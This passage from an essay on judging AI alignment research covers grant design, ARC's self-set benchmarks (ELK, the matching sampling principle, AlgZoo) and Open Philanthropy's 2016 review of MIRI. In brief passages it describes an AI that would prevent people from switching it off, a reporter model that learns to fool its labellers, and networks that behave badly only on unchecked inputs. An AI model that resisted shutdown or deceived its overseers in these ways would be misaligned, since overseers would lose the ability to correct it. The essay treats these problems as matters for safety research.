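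Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues recommend the ARPA model only for problems where the mission is clear, the technology is young enough to improve quickly, and the existing system is failing to develop it. AI safety has a mission and is arguably neglected. But a program director would struggle to write milestones for agent foundations, because researchers don't agree on what an intermediate version of the theory would look like.

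### Does a longer grant change what people do?

Newer work suggests that the length of a grant matters less than one might expect from the HHMI result. In a national survey for *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham offered academic researchers hypothetical grants whose size and length varied at random, and asked how each grant would change their research. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants reduced researchers' focus on speed. The effects were small, and respondents would give up very little money for a longer grant.

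Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably matters more for who applies than for how the winners behave. Their respondents were answering about hypothetical grants and may act differently with real ones. Still, the conclusion fits the HHMI study, which could not rule out selection as the explanation for its results. The tenure result agrees with Manso's argument that job security and a long horizon work together.

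The harm from interruptions in funding is clearer. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked NIH grant records to tax and employment data. In laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant, they found that a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%. Many of those people seem to have left the country for good, and they became far less likely to publish. A funder can therefore do harm by deciding late, even if it plans to renew.

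### What carries over to alignment research

The scientists in the HHMI study had already shown that they could do excellent work, and HHMI today recruits researchers with years of independent work behind them. Many applicants for alignment funding have a much shorter record, and some are changing fields. Patience costs a funder less when the researcher has succeeded before, and Halac and colleagues' result suggests that it becomes expensive when the funder can't tell strong researchers from weak ones.

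HHMI investigators also kept publishing. They were under no pressure to produce a particular paper by a particular date, but they wrote papers throughout, other biologists tried to build on them, and citations accumulated whether or not HHMI tracked them. The study could count hits and flops only because this record existed. A group that keeps its results private for five years gets the same patience but leaves no such record for advisers to review at the end.

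Feedback is the condition alignment research is least able to meet. In Manso's model, everyone can tell a success from a failure. If the researcher in the earlier example misreads the first year's result one time in five, the value of exploring falls from 1.04 successes to 0.99, which makes the familiar method better again. In agent foundations, such a misreading could last for years, and a longer grant would only prolong it.

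Some of the lessons still apply despite these differences. A funder can promise several years of support and say in advance what the final review will consider, so that the fear of an unlucky first year doesn't push researchers into low-risk projects. It can ask for a researcher's five best pieces of work, in any form, and have specialists question the researcher about them, though specialists who can judge relevance as well as correctness may be hard to find. It can also give two years' notice before ending a grant, as HHMI does. An independent alignment researcher usually has no university post to fall back on, so losing a grant suddenly would probably hurt them more than it would a biology professor.

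## Tests that researchers set for themselves

A group funded for several years still needs to find out, well before any final review, whether it is making progress. ARC is a useful case because it has changed its own test more than once since 2021 and has publicly explained why.

### Build and break

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents ARC's method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter, the component that answers questions about the vault. The breaker tries to describe a situation in which that training would fail. If the breaker finds one, the builder has to repair or drop the strategy.

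The simplest strategy is to reward the reporter when it agrees with human labellers. It fails in the first round because the reporter could learn to simulate the labellers and give the answers they would give. The builder might then give the labellers more cameras and more time, and the breaker can respond by describing a burglary that would still fool them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could reject a bad idea as soon as someone thought of a counterexample, because the test didn't require training a model. The rejection was also clear, because ARC wanted a strategy that would work in the worst case, and one plausible failure was enough to rule one out.

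The game is much less informative about progress. It doesn't measure how often the bad case would come up in a real system. A strategy that fails only in bizarre circumstances loses, just like one that fails immediately, so ARC could get closer to a solution without any change in its score. A strategy that survived wouldn't be proven either, since the breaker might have run out of ideas. ARC also played both sides, apart from the outsiders who entered its prize contest.

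### From honest answers to explanations

ARC next wanted to know whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, so it needed to define "reason" precisely. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took up part of this problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They asked whether there is a general way to estimate a quantity by reasoning about how it arises, when nobody can prove its exact value.

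"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" takes its title from the practice of assuming that two things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. A later ARC post illustrates this with a circuit that takes three random bits. It checks whether the first and second are both 1, then whether the second and third are both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. Each check passes a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. The estimate is wrong because both checks use the second bit. Pointing this out allows the estimate to be corrected, and is a small example of what ARC calls an explanation.

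*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim of combining formal proof with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. ARC wanted to do this with arguments it called heuristic explanations. These would be mathematical objects, possibly as large and unreadable as the network itself, and a computer program would use them to predict what the network does.

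ARC then needed a way to grade explanations. One answer was surprise accounting, which counts, in bits, how much coincidence remains once the explanation is given, including any coincidence within the explanation. Checking that a number is positive when it could equally have been negative adds one bit to the total. An explanation is complete when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

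The smallest network that ARC analyses in its post on *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, has 10 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It picks the smaller of two numbers and fails about once in 13,000 tries. To explain this accuracy, ARC checked 10 signs and 4 sizes (14 bits), made 4 comparisons between coefficients (4 bits), and confirmed that two further pairs of coefficients matched to one part in 2,048 (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC thought this was plausibly about as much information as training had put into the network, and concluded that it understood the network fully.

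The word "plausibly" is needed because nobody measured how many bits of selection the training had supplied. The method is even harder to apply to larger networks. ARC later conceded that in this period it had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress or deciding that a method was good enough. It could reject explanations, but it couldn't easily tell whether a year's work had gone well.

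The team also tried a more practical problem, estimating the chance that a language model produces a very rare output. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the model's internals beat plain random sampling. The team then moved to much simpler networks and a more precise goal.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* set out the target of estimating how often an AI model would produce a catastrophic output by analysing the network's structure. A developer could use this estimate to train the model to produce fewer catastrophes. Given a program that labels each output as catastrophic or not, the developer could instead run the model on many random inputs and count the catastrophes, but that is impractical if they are very rare.

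ARC's benchmark is the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computing. If a network's outputs have variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for any kind of network and any N, some method given a short explanation of the network can do at least as well by reasoning from structure, with roughly the same amount of computing. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but aims only to match it in general because some networks contain randomness that has no shorter description.

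ARC found that, under the first version of its principle, the explanation could contain the answer and the method would copy it. So ARC changed the principle to require good answers on average to randomly drawn questions, whose answers the explanation can't list in advance.

The method also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. ARC gives the example of a network that looks as if it should average 0 but outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic method may count only the inputs tested, so its estimate is 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, or close to 0. If the true average is 1, the method is badly wrong unless it is given an explanation of why.

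ARC requires methods to be mechanistic because it worries about networks that behave well on every input people are likely to check and badly on others. A method that generalises from examples would miss the bad behaviour. Outsiders can verify a method's error and how much computation it uses, but they have to take ARC's word for whether it is mechanistic.

In the builder-breaker game, one counterexample defeats a proposal, and no success is ever final. The newer sampling benchmark has a different weakness. Anyone can confirm a success on a given kind of network by experiment or proof, but a failed attempt never refutes the principle, which claims only that a good method exists. ARC can always reply that nobody has found the right explanation yet.

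### Three one-in-a-million conditions

In ARC's motivating example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one output in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ outputs to find one case, which would take about 32,000 years at a million outputs per second. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the results. That takes about 3 million samples, or three seconds at the same rate.

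These figures are right as orders of magnitude, but 3 million samples would give a poor estimate. A one-in-a-million condition fails to appear in a million samples about 37% of the time, so about 75% of attempts would miss at least one of the three conditions and produce an estimate of zero. With 100 million samples for each condition, the standard error of the final estimate falls to about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ outputs to match that, so knowing the structure still reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100 billion.

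The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger sets off all three, they occur together and the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. If the first condition rules out the second, the true probability is zero.

A few million samples would expose complete overlap, because the first output to meet one condition would also meet the other two. But if the overlap were partial and the true chance of all three were 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate, seeing a single case would take about a trillion samples. So the evidence for independence has to come from understanding how the network works, and the example assumes that understanding. ARC calls the example simplistic and expects real networks to have far more complicated structure.

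### Results on random networks

ARC began with problems that have no learned structure. By late 2025 it had methods for estimating how much space a set of randomly placed boundaries leaves open, and how often a random logical formula is true. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats these as variations of one problem. None of them needs an explanation, because a random instance has no particular structure to identify.

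The main result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks, with random weights, as they are before training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output without running the network. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from summary statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. Tracking more complicated statistics improves the estimate but takes more computation.

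The researchers prove that, for any fixed number of layers, their best method is faster than sampling at the same accuracy by a factor equal to the network's width, if the target error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four.

Rare events are closer to ARC's real concern, and the method also did well on them. Sampling 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method had a relative error under 30% on events a hundred times rarer.

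The same paper reports that with eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked the most complicated statistics in the experiment, although the theory predicts that a wider network would reverse this. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make it fast on real hardware.

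The benchmark seems to have improved the research itself. The basic algorithm dates from the 2022 work on the presumption of independence. The 2026 work added only technical details, which ARC says it found only because it was trying to beat sampling. Wu and colleagues show that without these details, the error stops shrinking as networks get wider, and the method no longer keeps up with sampling. The new goal also produced something that referees could assess, and anonymous reviewers commented on the paper's first version.

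This success counts for less as a test because ARC already believed it had solved the case of random networks when it published the principle, so outsiders never saw it commit to that target and then reach it. Trained networks are a better test because ARC named them as unsolved in advance.

### Results on trained networks

The method for random networks relies on the activity inside them being nearly Gaussian, with small deviations that it can track in order of importance. Training can make a few complicated deviations very important, and the method would miss them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the explanation every time training updates the network, but ARC doesn't have one yet.

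*AlgZoo* shows how much work remains. The three networks below each take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How ARC's analysis did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling; full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling; "more or less" full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

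In the largest of these, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 internal units do. Together they track the largest number so far, sometimes leaving out a recent entry. ARC then used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that gets 99% accuracy. But most of the original network's other units are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to the hand-built network or control the errors in its approximations.

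That result fails ARC's own standard because the analysis doesn't estimate the accuracy well enough, though it would be a respectable partial result by a looser standard. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and it has challenged other researchers to try. To rule out a lucky guess, a method has to do well on average over many slightly altered copies of the network. Frontier models have trillions of parameters, so a test that a method can fail on a 432-parameter network leaves ARC little room to exaggerate its progress.

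### What would count as failure

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer gives his personal view of the agenda. He describes a plan to watch a model as it trains, record each piece of structure as it appears, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate.

ARC wants to follow a network's training because finding the network's structure afterwards may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in the same way, no analysis of the finished network would uncover them. ARC therefore conjectures that researchers can build an explanation of a network as it trains, with about as much computation as the training itself.

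Winer writes that ARC doesn't have a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure that it fully understands, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, and he considers the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC has mostly set aside anomaly detection, the idea that grew most directly out of ELK. Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and he doesn't get the sense that any of his colleagues can either.

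In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was coming back as executive director. His plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. He argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour.

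He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before highly capable AI makes its work obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Because the bet is now "specific and falsifiable", he thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

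This is more than most research groups offer a funder. In the comments, Christiano adds that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. But neither he nor Winer names a problem that would end the programme if it were still unsolved by a set date. "Continued failure" could go on for a long time, and because failed attempts can't refute the principle, only a deadline would make them a reason to stop. The 432-parameter network is an obvious candidate for the problem.

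The wording of such a test matters when an outsider claims to have solved it. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* said he had computed that network's accuracy exactly from its weights. His summary, which an AI system wrote, doesn't compare the compute his method used with the compute needed for sampling, as ARC's challenge requires. He was also keeping the code private, so readers can't tell whether he had passed.

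ARC began by asking how to make a model report what it knows, and its best results are now about the average output of untrained networks. It has given a reason for each step, so this isn't drift in the sense used here. Christiano still includes the original problem in the plan, but near the end. ARC would first explain pure computations, then patterns in observable data, and only after that refer to hidden facts, such as whether the diamond in its original example is really there. Christiano calls his ideas about this last stage far from a complete story.

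Funders should treat ARC's work on random networks as good evidence that the group can solve hard, well-defined problems, but as weak evidence about ELK. ARC would be drifting if it kept collecting results on random networks, neglected trained ones, and still described this as progress on the whole plan. So far its writers have been clear about the gap between these results and the plan. ARC has also promoted a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, on obstacles to its agenda.

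### Machine-checked proof

Mathematical researchers can test a result the older way, by proving it. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, readers can rely on the theorem without trusting the author or finding a referee with time to check it. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs in this form, so the check is becoming easier to use, including for researchers without colleagues nearby to read their work.

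A proof assistant settles only one of the three things a reviewer can judge, the correctness of a theorem exactly as written. Wu and colleagues' theorems, for example, assume that the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers, are polynomials. Their experiments mostly use a function that isn't a polynomial. They believe that the result extends to this function with additional effort, but a proof assistant would certify only the polynomial case. It also would not show whether a theorem about random networks helps with trained ones.

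In agent foundations, where the main doubt is whether results are relevant, easily produced proofs could even make a group's research record harder to interpret. A long, difficult proof used to be some sign that a skilled person thought the question was worth months of effort. If an AI system can produce one in a day, a group can publish many correct theorems without having made that judgement about any of them.

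Proof is also too demanding a standard for some purposes. ARC supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others on proving facts about the performance of small networks, and considered it a useful starting point. But ARC thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, so it settles for estimates that may be wrong and checks them against sampling.

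### Trials on practical tasks

A group can test whether its method helps with a job that somebody needs done. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with sparse autoencoders. These translate the activity inside a network into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice.

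In 2025 the team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, whose title gives both the finding and the team's decision. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it among the company's safety work, along with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues.

This kind of test is hard to argue with because it compares the method with an alternative. A team that wants to flag harmful requests, for example, can check whether its elaborate tool catches more of them than a simple classifier does. Interesting-looking features don't count unless they improve the result. The DeepMind team also made its negative result public and changed its plans, so other groups could consider the result when deciding whether to continue with the same tool.

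ARC drew nearly the opposite lesson from the debate that followed between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability. It then released *AlgZoo* and argued that ambitious interpretability had spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC reasoned that a tool that gives a partial picture of a huge model might well disappoint in practice, so researchers should first understand small models completely. Christiano says he understands why others prefer more pragmatic work, since he regards both ARC's agenda and traditional ambitious interpretability as extremely hard.

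Experiments can't easily settle the disagreement between the two positions because a practical trial favours methods that are useful now. ARC's methods for random networks would lose almost any such trial today, and so would many ideas that will never work. A trial also needs a task whose answers people can check. A post on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, another leading AI company, notes that many alignment failures, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), have public benchmarks. It contrasts these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. On those tasks, flawed human judgement can let a researcher's errors pass unnoticed.

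## Expert review commissioned by a funder: MIRI in 2016

ARC sets its own tests and judges most of the results itself. A funder can get a second opinion by asking experts to review the research before it decides on a grant. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, when it was considering a grant to MIRI, and later published about half of the reviews. MIRI published its replies, along with the forecasts it had made before the reviews came in. Few AI safety research groups have had such a thorough public assessment.

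### Who reviewed what

Open Philanthropy had talked with MIRI for years but still found its research hard to judge. The topics often didn't fit into any academic subfield, so few people had the background to evaluate them. Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, received five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. One was about getting a computer system to reason reliably about computations like its own, and the other four were about logical uncertainty.

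| Result | State in 2016 | Outside reviews | Inside reviews | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Conference paper | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Unfinished draft | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Preprint | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Preprint | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | Not written up | 0 | 2 | 0 |

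Four of Open Philanthropy's regular technical advisors wrote the inside reviews of the first four papers: Paul Christiano (then at Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, but there were only seven outside reviews, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference.

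Daniel Dewey, the program officer for risks from advanced AI, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety, and had many conversations with its staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss what they had read.

Beckstead gave the two groups different questions. He listed them in an email to Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, which Soares later made public in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He asked the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved our understanding of how to reason when one can't work out every consequence of what one knows. He asked the advisors to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda on its own terms, and whether more results like them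 would help reduce the risk from AI.

This division makes sense, but it meant that only people the funder already relied on judged relevance, the main doubt about agent foundations.

The reviewers had to estimate a result's difficulty by saying who could match it and how quickly. Answers could range from a result that a graduate student in the reviewer's department could match in about a month to one that only a few people in the field could match in six months. A funder learns more from this than from a score out of ten, because when two reviewers disagree, it is clear what they disagree about.

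### The theorem-proving paper

Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will treat its own successor the same way, so the program has to rely on proofs from a program very like itself. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, which seems to rule out that kind of reliance. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a way around the problem in HOL, a logic used in proof assistants. They assume that a chain of n extremely large infinite sets exists. Each round of self-checking uses up one set, so the program can go through n rounds.

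The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) admired the work. The reviewer knew of no earlier system that allowed a tower of self-checking of any height in a general-purpose logic, and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have begun such a project immediately. Few people have both the knowledge of the foundations of mathematics and the software skill it needs. One of those 20 could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, though the design decisions were less predictable.

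The same reviewer pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried their method on any actual self-updating program. They also seemed not to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

Both advisors who reviewed the paper doubted that it mattered for safety, because they expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb or probabilities rather than prove theorems about themselves. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual for safety research. The other considered it about as promising as other safety proposals, because its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than most but, if they held, the case for its relevance was much stronger.

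### The two preprints on logical uncertainty

"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, is about how to assign sensible probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture. No program can compute perfectly consistent probabilities for all such statements, so Garrabrant and colleagues designed one that approaches them in stages. Its estimate for each statement converges to a single value, which is 1 if the statement is provable from the axioms. They also proved that the program meets a stricter condition on sequences of statements in which each implies the next.

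One outside reviewer thought the theorems appeared correct and the paper was clear but not particularly interesting, for five reasons. Nobody had explained why these conditions were the right ones. The program's running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), which is already about 10⁷⁷ steps at n = 8. Someone who needs an answer soon must use an early estimate, and the reviewer strongly suspected that there was no way to tell how close it was to the final value. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, the final value might not be a useful probability at all. There was also no obvious way to start the program with prior beliefs.

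The reviewer had also looked, not very carefully, at two or three other MIRI papers, and wrote that its researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed", but called the paper's significance largely subjective and wanted natural examples in which the new program gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

The advisor whose review is public objected instead that the conditions concern how strong a reasoner eventually becomes and imply little about safety. A system that misses some patterns could be safe if it is suitably uncertain, while a system that meets every condition could still be certain of something false, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The advisor preferred research on flaws in working systems. One example was a popular method for learning from rewards that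 made systems systematically too optimistic until researchers found a fix. The advisor added that they might well have misunderstood the result.

In their paper on unbounded delays, Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor study how a system can learn to predict the outputs of long computations. A forecaster can check a prediction of tomorrow's weather the next day, but has to wait longer and longer for the results of ever longer computations, and some may never arrive. The paper describes an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as the best possible forecaster, if that forecaster is among those it learns from.

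This paper received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of the main theorem and concluded that nobody could yet rely on it, though it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer also thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a study of what to do when computing power is limited. The other outside reviewer wasn't convinced that all the arguments were rigorous and thought the paper added very little.

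The two reviewers disagreed considerably about the paper's difficulty and novelty. One thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher who knew the field would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. One believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays, while the other listed nine related works and named a 2013 theorem that already covered some cases. A funder that had hired only one of them would have received a confident but misleading account of both.

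The advisor's review of this paper was also mostly unfavourable, but after talking to other reviewers, the advisor recognised a link between logical uncertainty and safety that the advisor had missed. If an AI system considers a very wide range of possible models of the world, its main source of error may become limited computing power instead of a wrong model, and a theory of logical uncertainty could help. The advisor remained uneasy about the approach but thought someone should explore it. This supports MIRI's view that reviewers needed conversation as well as papers, although the advisor's rating of the paper stayed low.

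### The funder's conclusions

Open Philanthropy reported that its internal and external reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It made an exception for the theorem-proving paper and said that "Optimal Predictors" received very mixed reviews. Its advisors thought the results together were roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would do substantially more in that time.

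The estimate fits the reviewers' figures for individual papers, which ranged from a day or two to somewhat less than a year. But it covers only the five results, and Soares later counted ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. It also covers only the time a competent person would need to reproduce the results once somebody had posed the questions, so it doesn't include the work of finding those questions or measure the value of the results.

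Most of the advisors didn't think solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its verdict on the agenda's relevance particularly tentative and gave MIRI a third of the largest annual sum it had considered.

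The public record is less detailed for the day-long meeting than for the papers. The grant page gives the meeting's conclusions but not the reasoning, which Open Philanthropy promised to add later. Readers therefore can't see how the advisors' separate doubts led to a judgement about the whole agenda, though they can follow an objection to a particular lemma in detail.

### What MIRI predicted

Beckstead had asked Soares to forecast the reviews and say which outcomes should count as informative. Soares gave probabilities for each of the four papers, though he hadn't thought hard about them and expected to change them on reflection. The table shows his probabilities for the outside reviews.

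| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | How the reviews turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent, not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, with problems in the proof |

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and mostly in line with these predictions. That is fair for the two preprints. Soares foresaw the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored the standard simplifications of the field of online learning. He was wrong about the other two outcomes that are easiest to check. He expected most reviewers not to understand the theorem-proving paper, but it received the warmest review. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, and one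 reviewer did.

Soares was more hopeful about how the advisors would rate progress on MIRI's own terms. He gave "Inductive Coherence" a 45% chance of a good rating for such progress, but only a 20% chance of a good rating for its importance to AI risk. He also thought it 70% likely that Christiano would see the two preprints together as real progress on logical uncertainty. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors about MIRI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might be because he understood the problem more deeply, having thought about it the longest.

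MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for the necessary discussion. If MIRI was right, the funder could learn very little from a lukewarm review. But the fact that MIRI correctly predicted lukewarm reviews doesn't show that lack of time caused them, because a group that knew its papers were minor would have made the same prediction.

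### Two standards of progress

Before the reviews, MIRI sent Open Philanthropy a more radical argument in an email by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its senior researchers. He thought that progress in AI safety at that stage mostly meant becoming clearer about the problems. For example, people joke that they would like an AI to have an off switch but that holding the switch might be dangerous. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it couldn't reach the goal if it were off. In his view, progress begins when somebody turns the joke into an open problem, in this case how to build an AI that has no preference about whether people press the switch. This problem is called utility indifference.

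The next step is a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and one that works with real machine learning comes much later. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because anyone who has studied the failure knows not to start in the same place.

In his account, a result's difficulty is a poor measure of its value. An impressive proof in a MIRI result is a sign that its researchers are still "flailing around" in that subject. The techniques that people will use in a safe AI probably have a simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem for years will think they could have come up with it themselves.

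Yudkowsky has a point, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards. If he is right, the question about how long a graduate student would need measures the wrong thing. But his account also makes it hard for a funder to tell a deep, simple idea from a trivial one. He says the benefit comes from posing problems crisply enough for others to see that they are open. A funder could check that by watching whether people outside MIRI take up the problems, though this would take longer than one round of reviews.

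### Soares's replies

Soares answered the published reviews in 24 numbered comments and agreed with much of what the reviewers wrote. He accepted that the lack of natural examples was a weakness of "Inductive Coherence", and that neither preprint was compelling alone. The harsher reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought a graduate student could do the work in days, and Soares wrote that he agreed with pretty much all of that review. He also called the proof of the main theorem "a bit lax". As happens in good peer review, Taylor published clarifications of the disputed steps, and MIRI added them to the paper.

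Soares rejected some criticisms on technical grounds. A reviewer had wondered why the paper on delays ignored the simplest method, which gives each forecaster a weight that grows or shrinks with its record and then averages the predictions. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, each of a series of fair coin tosses fixes the outcome of a long run of predictions, and the results arrive only when the run ends. After a run that lands heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has an excellent record, so the method gives that forecaster almost all the weight. The next toss is still fair, so the method's next predictions are far too confident. Any mathematician can check this reply, and the reviewer seems to have missed the example.

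Other disagreements were about purpose. Reviewers complained that MIRI's algorithms were absurdly slow, but Soares wasn't looking for practical ones. The best existing theories of ideal learning can't be computed at all, so for him a doubly exponential running time was an improvement. He also denied that MIRI expected AI systems to reason by formal proof. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and because the simplest model of a reasoner with limited time is one unsure about such claims.

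He said the two preprints were valuable because of how they related to each other. "Inductive Coherence" gives probabilities that respect logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" gives probabilities that respect observed patterns. For example, after seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should consider 5 and 3 equally likely for some distant digit, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. The obvious brute-force way of doing one turned out to be incompatible with the obvious way of doing the other. Trying to combine them led to logical induction, which MIRI considered much more important than either preprint.

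One advisor had noticed from a MIRI blog post that the two ideas were hard to reconcile and thought this might be the more interesting part. But the review form covered one paper at a time, which made it easy to miss a result that depended on reading two papers together.

Soares traced most of the disagreement about relevance to two questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought, compared with them, that basic research could more easily change what kind of advanced AI people build first. Reviewing a theorem could not settle either question. He admitted that MIRI chose its problems partly by mathematical intuitions that are hard to explain, and hoped that people could judge those intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to.

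### Which work did the reviewers see?

Open Philanthropy used the five results to judge MIRI's progress on its agenda as a whole, but they were a biased sample for that purpose. It had asked MIRI to favour the work of newer staff because it wanted to know what MIRI would produce if it hired more people. That was a sensible question, since a larger grant would have paid for four to six more researchers. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI had done jointly with Christiano, who was by then one of the judges. Favouring newer staff probably made the sample understate MIRI's overall progress.

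Logical induction, the result MIRI thought most impressive, had no outside review. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation in person. Neither was independent of MIRI, since Dewey had also worked with its researchers. The professors therefore judged two steps towards the result without seeing the result itself. MIRI chose to keep the result confidential, but a few months' delay might have solved the problem.

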